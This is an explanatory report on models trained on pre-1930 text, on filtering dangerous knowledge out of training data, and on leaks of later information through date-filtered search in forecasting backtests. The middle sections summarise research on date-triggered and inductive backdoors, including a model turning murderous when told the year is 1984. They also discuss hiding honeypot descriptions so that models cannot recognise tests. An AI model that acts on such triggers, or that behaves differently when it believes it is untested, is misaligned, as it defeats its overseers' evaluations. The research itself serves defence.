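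Nobody seems to have tested that yet. In April the talkie team said they were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer. *Time Machine Experiments*, which appeared in September, still describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. TypewriterLM, from June, is about half talkie's size and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and was trained on 80 billion tokens. Finance researchers have trained models with yearly cutoffs in this century so that forecasting tests don't reward hindsight, but the largest that Luo and colleagues list also has 4 billion parameters.

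### Can an old library yield new physics?

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, the smallest model in the table, and described it in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). Hla wanted to test whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 could arrive at the ideas behind quantum theory and relativity. The prompts described observations from the experiments that led physicists to those theories, and the model had to explain them. Some answers stated that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent at a single place. Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning but saw glimpses of intuition.

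There are good reasons to discount even the glimpses. In 1900 a physicist had to notice that a handful of results, out of thousands, couldn't be reconciled with accepted theory. A model given those results together in a prompt doesn't have to find them. The answers are also hard to score, because a reader who knows modern physics can read it into a vague sentence. Isaac Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss this at length, so a remark about light coming in portions may only repeat his idea. Max Planck's contribution in 1900 was a formula that matched the measured radiation from hot objects, and a remark without a formula doesn't predict any measurement.

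Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from responses that modern language models had written freely. Those responses could carry a modern way of thinking about physics, even if none mentions quanta. The test of historical events wouldn't detect this, because it covers wars and treaties.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious version. He would give a system all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he described this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February. Hassabis means it as a test of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. At the summit, he said he expected such a system within five to ten years, according to The News International's *New AGI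 benchmark*. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since shortened this to two or three years.

The 1911 test is a more realistic version of the falling-apple argument, in which the system would have a very helpful library instead of a webcam. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. But much of this work was in German, and talkie's text is almost all English, so an English-only corpus would make the test harder than the one Einstein faced.

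Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering formal proof, but lack what the test demands, a mechanism for inventing a new kind of explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts his argument that a system that learns by correcting its errors would have had almost no error to correct in 1911, because Newton's theory worked extremely well. Faced with the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, such a system would have proposed an undiscovered planet, as astronomers of the time did.

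Zahavy also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. This weakens the argument as applied to 1911, because one of the most important assumptions was already in print. A model would still have to pick it out from everything else in print and trust it over a theory that had succeeded for two centuries. The main disagreement is whether that takes a special mechanism or just a great deal of competent searching, and no experiment so far offers much evidence either way.

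If talkie or GPT-1900 fails to derive general relativity, we can't infer that the withheld text made the difference, because a model that can write only one-line programs would fail even with a modern physics textbook in its training data. Large models can solve much harder problems. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert most of a day. Accuracy changed little when the researchers cut off internet access, perhaps because the models had absorbed much of the literature in training.

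Those problems called for known methods, and Astra had been trained on a century of physics that a 1911 model would lack. So its success doesn't show that a large model would pass Hassabis's test either. A proper experiment would need a very capable model trained only on very old text, but the amount of surviving text limits how capable such a model can be. The talkie team estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. Developers might make up some of the difference by training the model to reason on mathematics problems, which needn't contain modern facts. They would have to vet each problem as carefully as the old text, because a single physics journal from after the cutoff could ruin the result.

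### Removing a subject instead of a period

Talkie's training data omits computing because it omits everything after 1930. A developer worried about one danger can instead remove only the text relevant to it and keep the rest up to date. The main experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. They flagged documents with a list of suspect terms, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

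The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the finished models further on a chosen set of text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Methods that try to suppress the knowledge after ordinary training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The filtered models' resistance is valuable when anyone can download a model's parameters, because the developer can't stop others from retraining it.

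But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied relevant information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, because they could still read a scientific text and answer questions about it. A developer who filters the training data and then connects the model to the web, or to a frozen copy of it, therefore restores access to most of what the filter removed, unless someone filters that source too. Retrieval depends on the model's ability to read and use new text, so the developer can't simply remove that ability and has to decide which documents the model may see.

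Later work has mostly strengthened the protection against retraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models on an already filtered corpus, alternating ordinary training steps, which improve text prediction, with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. This doesn't stop an attacker who can paste the text into a prompt, because that requires no retraining.

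Filtering may be more effective in larger models in one respect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, studied models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to the summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. One might expect the opposite if larger models could fill in the gaps for themselves. However, the study compared each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models gain more from having the missing text. The largest model was also tiny beside a commercial one, so the study wouldn't detect inference that appears only in very capable models.

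Filtering also depends on identifying the text to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at the scale of a training corpus a critical challenge. It describes an alternative in which developers steer what a model learns from harmful text into a designated set of parameters, then delete those parameters. In one earlier test, this method still worked when only half of the harmful samples had been identified, whereas ordinary filtering fails in that situation. Some knowledge is hard even for a careful human reader to label, because the same page on viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and reserving the unfiltered one for trusted users.

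Rathi and Radford also suggest removing text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, such as descriptions of honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. A model that had never read about honeypots might find it harder to recognise one. They expect their results to apply here but didn't test this. The idea is weaker for a model with retrieval, which could look up the descriptions while working.

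### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering skills

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

The filter lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, but the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Anyone who looked only at the effect of the 2026 filter would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen. The figures don't explain why so much skill survived. Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of material, or the model may have built the skill from ordinary programming knowledge, which nobody could remove without ruining the product. The second explanation seems likely to account for a good part of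 it, because breaking into a program requires understanding how programs work, and a model that regularly repairs software gets plenty of practice in finding flaws.

Biological weapons may be a more favourable subject for filtering because more of the danger lies in particular facts and procedures that rarely appear elsewhere. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* also consisted largely of factual questions, which depend on stored knowledge. A hacking test requires a model to carry out a task, and the model can sometimes work out how from the system it is attacking. The two results are therefore compatible. They suggest that a filter can make a model ignorant of specific facts with modest drawbacks, but is much less able to remove a skill built from abilities that customers pay for.

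### Facts that survive as hints

Even if a filter removes every explicit statement of a fact, a model may still infer it from the remaining data. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), with models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and a city identified by a code number. No single distance identifies the city, but the trained model could state that it was Paris and answer further questions on that basis, with none of the distances in its prompt and no written reasoning. Other models inferred that a coin was biased from many separate tosses, or wrote down the definition of a function after seeing only examples of its inputs and outputs.

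The method was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. The model had also read about Paris thousands of times, so it only had to recognize Paris as the city behind the code number. The test would have been much harder if all knowledge of Paris had been removed from the model's training. Still, the experiment shows why people can't certify a body of text as safe by searching it for forbidden sentences.

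In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for species of birds. Although nobody had told it a date, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The researchers also trained a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, none of which identified him on its own, and the model adopted his persona.

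The bird experiment suggests that a model trained on dated documents may lack recent facts and also answer as if the documents described the present. This effect comes from training, so reading an old page in a search result wouldn't necessarily cause it.

### When the date itself changes a model's behaviour

Testing a model only on dated material can also miss how it behaves when given newer information. Sara Price and colleagues examined this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears. Testers naturally use material from before or around the time of training, so someone could hide a backdoor from them by making later news the trigger.

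The researchers first tested whether models can tell past events from future ones. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could separate the two with about 90% accuracy. The researchers then successfully trained models to switch to a planted behaviour when shown news headlines from after their training cutoff. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this backdoor fairly effectively, and more so than it removed simpler backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so it is risky to assume that date-triggered backdoors would be as easy to remove from today's systems.

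Text about events after a model's training cutoff can be harder for it to predict even if it can't identify that cutoff. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, said the model couldn't work out its cutoff date. But when the team measured how well talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, events after 1930 were clearly harder for it, with the sharpest rise in difficulty for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

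Betley and colleagues gave a model additional training on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the film *Terminator 2*. Telling it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, was enough to make it adopt the murderous goals of the original robot, although the additional training contained no examples of that behaviour. Price's team had to train their models to respond to the trigger, whereas this model derived both the trigger and the behaviour from information about the films from its earlier training.

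In all these cases researchers set out to produce the behaviour, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training creates it. But they do show that a model could pass any number of tests on pages saved before its training cutoff, then act differently once live search exposes it to later news. Testers can reduce this risk by including recent material, or convincing imitations of it. Restricting the deployed model to old pages as well would make the trigger rarer, but a user could still supply it by mentioning recent news, and an attacker could do so by inventing some.

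## Audits of search restricted to pages before a date

Restricting a model to old web pages requires a way to tell which pages are old, and the easiest is a search engine's date filter. Researchers who study forecasting have relied heavily on these filters. They have also checked them most thoroughly, because a filter that fails invalidates their results.

### Why forecasting tests need old pages

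Testing a forecasting model on events that haven't happened yet can take months or years, and by then the developer has usually released a newer model. Researchers therefore tend to backtest, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains. They pick a past date, give the model only information from before that date, and ask about later events whose outcomes they already know.

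FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives a typical case. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose training data end in July 2025, so the model couldn't know from training who would win New York's mayoral election that November. But any serious attempt to research the election would include the candidate Zohran Mamdani's Wikipedia article, and the current version reports that he won. Once the model has read that, the test no longer measures its ability to forecast the result.

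Forecasting questions are useful for detecting leaks because researchers know which later fact would reveal the answer to each question. They can look for that fact in the pages a search returns and measure how much it improves the forecast.

### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

Until 2026, the case against date filters rested on a few hand-picked examples. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) then tested the filters systematically, using 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the researchers ran them through Google with its "before:" operator and DuckDuckGo with its date-range setting. The cutoff was the day the question opened. They downloaded 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results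 for 389 of the questions.

There were too many pages for people to read, so a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged them. It received each page along with the question, the outcome and the cutoff date, and scored the worst leak on the page from 0 to 4. Its instructions included an invented question about whether countries X and Y would ratify treaty Z by 2024, with a cutoff in January 2021.

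- 0: nothing later, or nothing relevant, such as a copyright notice for 2024.
- 1: later information on the topic that wouldn't help, such as the renaming of a treaty working group in 2024.
- 2: a weak hint, such as news that X joined a related initiative in 2023.
- 3: a major clue, such as a ratification bill in X's parliament in 2023.
- 4: the answer itself, such as an official registry which records that X has ratified and Y isn't eligible to.

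Two people scored 134 of the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Most of its errors were off by one level, and it reached 0.85 out of 1 on a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones. For the answer-revealing pages, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed leaks and false alarms, was 0.82.

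| Questions with at least one page scoring | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher (on topic) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or higher (weak hint) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or higher (major clue) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the cutoff. On Google, the proportion was 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, and still 27% for cutoffs in 2025, which were about a year old or less. This difference is consistent with pages picking up new material as they age.

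The figure that matters depends on the filter's purpose. A forecasting researcher cares most about the bottom two rows. Someone who wants to hide the current date from a model, perhaps to avoid setting off a date-triggered backdoor, has to worry about much smaller leaks. For example, the copyright notice that scores 0 in the treaty example is harmless to the forecast, but it would reveal to a model that 2021 was long past.

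### How later information got in

A search restricted by date can return pages that were updated after the cutoff. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-launch database that met the date requirement because it was first published in 2017, but its owners had kept updating it through 2023.

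Some pages change every day by design. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for Apple shares, whose address and indexed date stay the same while the table gains new rows. No single date can describe such a page, so more accurate publication dates wouldn't fix the filter. Financial databases can have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues mention Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now hold only the revised figures, so a model tested on picking shares in 2000 could use earnings data that fraud had hidden from investors at the time.

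**Related content.** For the same missile question, the filter also returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing from after the cutoff. But the site displayed links to related articles beside it, and one snippet described a launch in December 2023. A reader who checked only the article would have judged the page safe.

A page can show a date earlier than some of its content. One question, with a search cutoff in November 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. One page the search returned, a tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election, gave 2020 as the date of its last update, but its text included the news that Finland had joined in 2023. Some researchers also check the date shown on the page itself, but this page would have passed that check too.

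A page can reveal the answer to a question by what it leaves out, and this kind of leak is the hardest to catch. One question, from October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The date filter let through a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with the date June 2025 in its web address. The timeline lists no such war, so a reader can reasonably conclude that there wasn't one.

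The inference works only because the timeline is thorough and visibly runs past 2024. An equally thorough timeline that stopped in 2021 would have revealed nothing. A filter that looks for sentences giving away the answer would miss this leak because there is no such sentence. El Lahib and colleagues capped omissions at a score of 3 because a page may leave something out for other reasons.

### What a leak does to the score

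Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A model that has found the result and gives the correct outcome a 98% chance scores 0.0004.

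El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. They chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer, then varied which pages the model could read.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
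| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Leaks cut the mean error by more than half. Pages that revealed the answer helped slightly more when pages with major clues were added, probably because the extra pages stopped the model from misreading a single snippet. A few confident mistakes raised the means far above the medians. On a typical question without retrieval, the model's forecast was about 30 percentage points from the outcome.

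A partial leak can produce most of the score improvement that a full leak would. A model that gives 30% to an event that happens scores 0.49. If a hint moves its forecast halfway to certainty, or 65%, its score falls to about 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this result for leaks through a model's training data, assuming that the hint points the right way, but the arithmetic is the same for leaks through search.

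### Why leak-free pages hardly helped

With leak-free pages the model scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than answering 50% every time. This experiment isn't enough to conclude that leak-free research is useless to language models, or that earlier reports of its benefits came from leaks.

To make the leak-free set, the researchers dropped every page with any information from after the cutoff, which also removed whatever those pages had correctly reported before it. Excluding a page like the missile database, for example, would remove the record of past launches that a forecaster would most want. Paleka and colleagues worry that filtering can also remove misleading sources. If an article pointed towards the wrong outcome before somebody updated it, discarding it means the model won't see a source that a real forecaster would have had to deal with.

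The model also had to sift through 73.5 pages per question, against 4.8 pages of strong leaks, and it couldn't run its own searches to follow up on anything promising. Agents that can search do better. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, put 287 questions to eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as of 1 July 2026. All eight forecast more accurately with retrieval, even when they could search only an archive of pages captured before that date. The models that read the most pages tended to improve the most.

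The average gain was 3.4 points on a rescaled Brier score, 100 × (1 − √Brier), where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best model without retrieval scored 55. Adding 3.4 points to that would lower the ordinary Brier score from about 0.20 to 0.17. On the same scale, replacing leak-free pages with strongly leaking ones raised gpt-oss-120b from 51 to 67. The two results come from different questions and models, and El Lahib and colleagues picked questions with a known leak, so the exact ratio between the gains means little. Still, leak-free pages seem to improve forecasts, though much less than leaking pages do.

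### How rare leaks add up

A filter can be right about almost every page and still let through the answers to a large share of questions. Suppose each page has a 0.5% chance of revealing the answer, independently of the others. A model that read 100 pages per question would see the answer to about 39% of questions (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). A model that read only five would see the answer to about 2.5%.

Leaks cluster on the same questions, because an outcome that one site reports usually appears on others. The 93 questions in the forecasting experiment averaged 2.6 pages that revealed the answer. If the exposed questions in the whole Google audit were similar, roughly one page in a hundred revealed an answer. At that rate, randomly scattered leaks would have exposed about two-thirds of the questions, but the audit found that 41% were exposed.

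By the same arithmetic, if the judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in a thousand, that alone would mark about 9% of questions as exposed. The human check can't rule this out, because its 134 documents included at least 19 at every score level and so contained far more leaks, and far fewer ordinary pages, than a random sample would. The true share of exposed questions may therefore be somewhat below 41%, but the judge also read only selected passages of very long pages and may have missed leaks in the rest. An error would have to be much larger than either of these to change the conclusion that the filters fail.

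### Screening live results with another model

El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or stored copies of pages, but they didn't test any remedy. Other researchers have built several.

Chai and colleagues keep the live web and place a second model between it and the forecasting agent. This model screens out anything that carries a date after the cutoff or gives away the answer. Across five forecasting models and 61 questions, scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 with screening. One question asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. Without screening, the agent gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three attempts. With screening, its guesses ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

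The screen still missed some leaks. One search result had a publication date of April 2019, but its text named the top film at the US box office for 13–15 March 2026, so the agent could simply copy the title. The screen also wrongly blocked a list of Oscar predictions that *Variety* had published two days before the nominations, because one of them turned out to be right. Since the screening model has the answer, it can remove good forecasts because they are accurate, which makes the test harder than the real task.

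Wang and colleagues avoid this by not showing their screening model the question or the answer. The model judges only whether people could have read the page before the cutoff, and withholds the whole page if it can't tell. In runs that relied on screened web search, it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the team had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort, it judged that 14 pages it had previously passed, or about 0.5%, disclosed later information. Most of these presumably didn't reveal an answer. But an agent may open dozens of pages per question, and at that rate it will sometimes read one that discloses later information.

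### Saving pages before the outcome

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's method of saving web pages before the outcome of a forecasting question is known. Staff write a question, and research agents immediately search the live web for pages that might be relevant and save them, typically 10,000 to 20,000. Once the outcome is known, the company can test any number of forecasting agents on the question, with search tools that return only the saved pages.

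*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and settled by December. Four leading models scored between 0.131 and 0.165. The copies were made before the outcomes, so later edits, new sidebars and false dates can't reveal what happened.

The order of the results can still reveal what happened after the cutoff. FutureSearch's tool sends each query to Google as it works today, then drops every page that isn't in the stored set. Google's ranking reflects what has become important since the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the date set before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article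 on how the Electoral College works. The article contains nothing from after the cutoff, but it belongs near the top only because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

FutureSearch acknowledges this possible leak, but its size is unknown. A virology institute at the top of the search results isn't enough for a model to infer a pandemic, but it might lead the model to assign one a slightly higher probability, and such partial hints are more useful than they seem.

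Restricting a model to stored pages also doesn't remove what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 when it answered these questions. FutureSearch therefore must keep writing new questions and collecting new pages as models are updated. The third edition of its test, used between June and August 2026, has 2,386 questions.

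A collection of pages stored in advance can also lack a page that would have mattered. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 especially difficult questions, and on 89 of them it favored the wrong outcome in all eight runs. They can't tell whether the stored pages lacked vital information, the question was too hard, or the actual outcome was unlikely.

### Looking up old copies afterwards

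Public web archives let researchers choose a past date without having planned for it. Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSage-EV*, use them in a test of how well agents analyse regularly published statistics, such as fuel prices and climate data. The agent's search goes through three steps:

1. A search tool called SearXNG turns the query into a list of web addresses.
2. The system looks up each address in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and accepts only copies captured before the cutoff.
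3. If Common Crawl has no such copy, the system asks the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for the copy closest to the cutoff, and discards it if it is from after that date.

The agent reads only the archived copy, so it doesn't see later changes to the page. An archive's capture date is also much better evidence than a date supplied by the page's owner. But the list of addresses in the first step comes from a search run today, so later events can still influence which old pages the agent sees.

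The system also loses any page that neither archive captured before the cutoff. As the team describes the third step, it can lose pages that the Wayback Machine holds, too. The system fetches the copy closest to the cutoff and discards it if it is dated after the cutoff. If one copy dates from a week before the cutoff and another from the day after, the system fetches the later copy and discards it, even though the earlier one was usable. The team leaves web search off by default and allows it only in scenarios it has checked.

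### Searching one closed archive

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces today's search engines with a fixed archive of 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, covering January 2024 to January 2026. Whenever the agent searches or opens something, the database checks each item's exact creation time against the cutoff. The system's own language-matching model ranks the results. That model came out in 2025, before most of the cutoff dates in the test, so it can't have learned much from later events. In a replay of 2024, however, its rankings could reflect later events. Wang and colleagues go further in their own archive by ranking results using only word counts from documents captured before the cutoff.

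The questions came from 216 markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit helped with sports and awards but hurt predictions on entertainment, where most of the markets were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted this. Models with the archive treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach the top, which led them away from the right answer.

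Those gains probably overstate how much retrieval helps. Ye and colleagues kept only markets where an automated check found strong support in the archive for the correct outcome. They needed markets that Reddit users had discussed, but this rule also removed those where the users were confidently wrong. The archive also excludes posts with few votes or comments. If some of those votes arrived after the cutoff, later interest in an event affected what the model could read about it.

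The choice of questions can leak answers even if the archive is perfect. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 could know the answer, and include the question, only because she had already died. A model that realises it is in a backtest can work this out without reading anything. At least 3.8% of the questions in a set that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had this flaw.

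## Measured losses in usefulness when sources are fixed or old

Forecasting researchers want models that don't know about later events, but for most other users this ignorance is a drawback. For example, an assistant that plans a museum visit from a stored copy of the web may give last year's opening hours, which the museum has since changed, or leave out a small exhibition because the copy doesn't include its page. It also can't book the ticket without a connection to the museum's site.

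These losses have different remedies. A newer copy would correct the opening hours and a larger one might include the exhibition, but no copy would let a user buy a ticket. Many experiments measure outdated facts and missing pages together, so developers often can't tell from a lower score whether to refresh the collection or enlarge it.

### Facts that have changed

In a simple model where 1% of the relevant facts change each month, the share still correct after *n* months is 0.99ⁿ, or about 83.5% after 18 months. If an answer depends on five of these facts and they change independently, all five would still be correct only about 40% of the time at that point.

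The 1% is an illustration, and real rates differ by subject. Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the facts change at a rate of 10% a month and the rest never change. The average in the first month is again 1%, but after 18 months only about 8.5% of the facts are out of date, because most of the changeable ones have already changed. But people tend to ask about new things, such as a law that has just come into force, so the share of bad answers can be much higher than the share of outdated facts.

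News is close to the worst case for a model without current sources. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about recent events, with and without internet access. Without it, they answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly, and their accuracy was 17.0 to 74.5 percentage points lower than with it. The model with the smallest loss lost little because it made poor use of live pages. No model scored above 21.5% offline, so one that lost only 17 points can't have scored above 38.5% with internet access. Some of the correct offline answers came from reasoning about what was likely to happen.

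Questions about long-settled facts show some of the smallest losses. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of Wikipedia-based questions that each require combining facts from more than one article. Sol scored 94.6% with a search tool and 89.7% from memory alone, a drop of only about five points.

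Many popular tests of search, such as HotpotQA, ask about stable facts more than recent news, so they understate the harm of old or missing sources. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) criticises such tests because models can often answer the questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured the problem by asking about recent, obscure facts. Without search, every model scored below 2%, compared with 20% to 44% on BrowseComp-Plus, an older test of hard-to-find facts. A model's rank on the older tests also didn't reliably predict how well it would do with live search, because part of its score on those tests came from what it already knew.

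Giving a model an outdated document can be worse than giving it none. *HoH* (2025) gave models passages containing the current answer to a question, then added outdated passages on the same subject. Accuracy fell by at least 20% in the mainstream models tested, and some did worse than random guessing. Without retrieval, models tended to express suitable uncertainty, but outdated passages could lead them to a harmful answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may be better at comparing dates. Cached search is still a particular concern, because a model may have no way to tell which of two undated copies is newer.

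Stronger models seem to depend less on the age of their sources, at least for subjects covered in their training. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, removed half or three-quarters of the words from abstracts of papers reporting scientific breakthroughs and asked agents to restore them. The agents could search Google with a cutoff three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. The cutoff mattered less for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both are old models now, and the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o reasoned better or had read more of the papers in training.

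Access to current pages helps only if the model uses it, so *Look It Up* (2025) measures both how often models search when they need to and whether they answer correctly. It turns questions such as who ran a company in 2021 into questions about who runs it now, choosing cases where the answer changed after the models' training cutoffs. A model that learned the former chief executive's name in training may answer without checking.

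### Pages that nobody stored

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of stored and live pages. It describes an agent that answers questions about images, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. In 246 cases where the agent had run a text search, the researchers sent the same queries to Google and to a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2025. The agent answered correctly 64.1% of the time with Google's results and 56.1% with Wikipedia's.

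The copy was recent, so most of the eight-point loss probably came from losing access to pages outside Wikipedia and to Google's better search software. Search software alone can make a larger difference. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same 100,195 stored documents and varied the search program. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer program that matches text by meaning. The same change raised the weaker GPT-4.1 from 14.6% to 35.4%, and it scored 93.5% when the researchers put all the relevant documents into its prompt.

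The model's score also depended on how much of each document it could see. Search results were limited to the first 512 tokens of each document to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, this limit cut the answer from every document that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. If a company's assistant performs badly on a stored collection, the company may therefore already have the right pages and need a better way to find and read them.

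BrowseComp-Plus scores shouldn't be compared with scores on BrowseComp, the live-web test that supplied its questions. Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions and kept the 830 for which they could collect and verify all the evidence. They dropped 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the supporting pages that an AI model had cited. In some cases, the model had invented the address. By design, the test's document collection can answer all the remaining questions, so the test captures almost none of the usefulness lost when pages are missing.

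Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured that loss by checking the same 830 questions against ClimbMix, a collection that wasn't built for them. It contains 553 million web documents that the chipmaker Nvidia selected for training language models. The team broke each question into separate facts and looked for a document to support each one. Only 57 questions (7%) passed every check.

That figure overstates the loss for an ordinary user. One rejected question asked for a poet whose works were hidden in a dry well after her death. ClimbMix had documents about the poet and her husband, but the team found none about the well. A person might still have guessed her identity from the other clues. The team also rejected questions when the missing fact only confirmed an answer that the other facts had already established. It relied on keyword search, which can miss a document that uses different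 words. A parallel project with a looser standard found 232 BrowseComp questions that could be answered from English Wikipedia alone. Still, a collection of half a billion documents can cover almost every subject and lack the one page needed to answer a very specific question.

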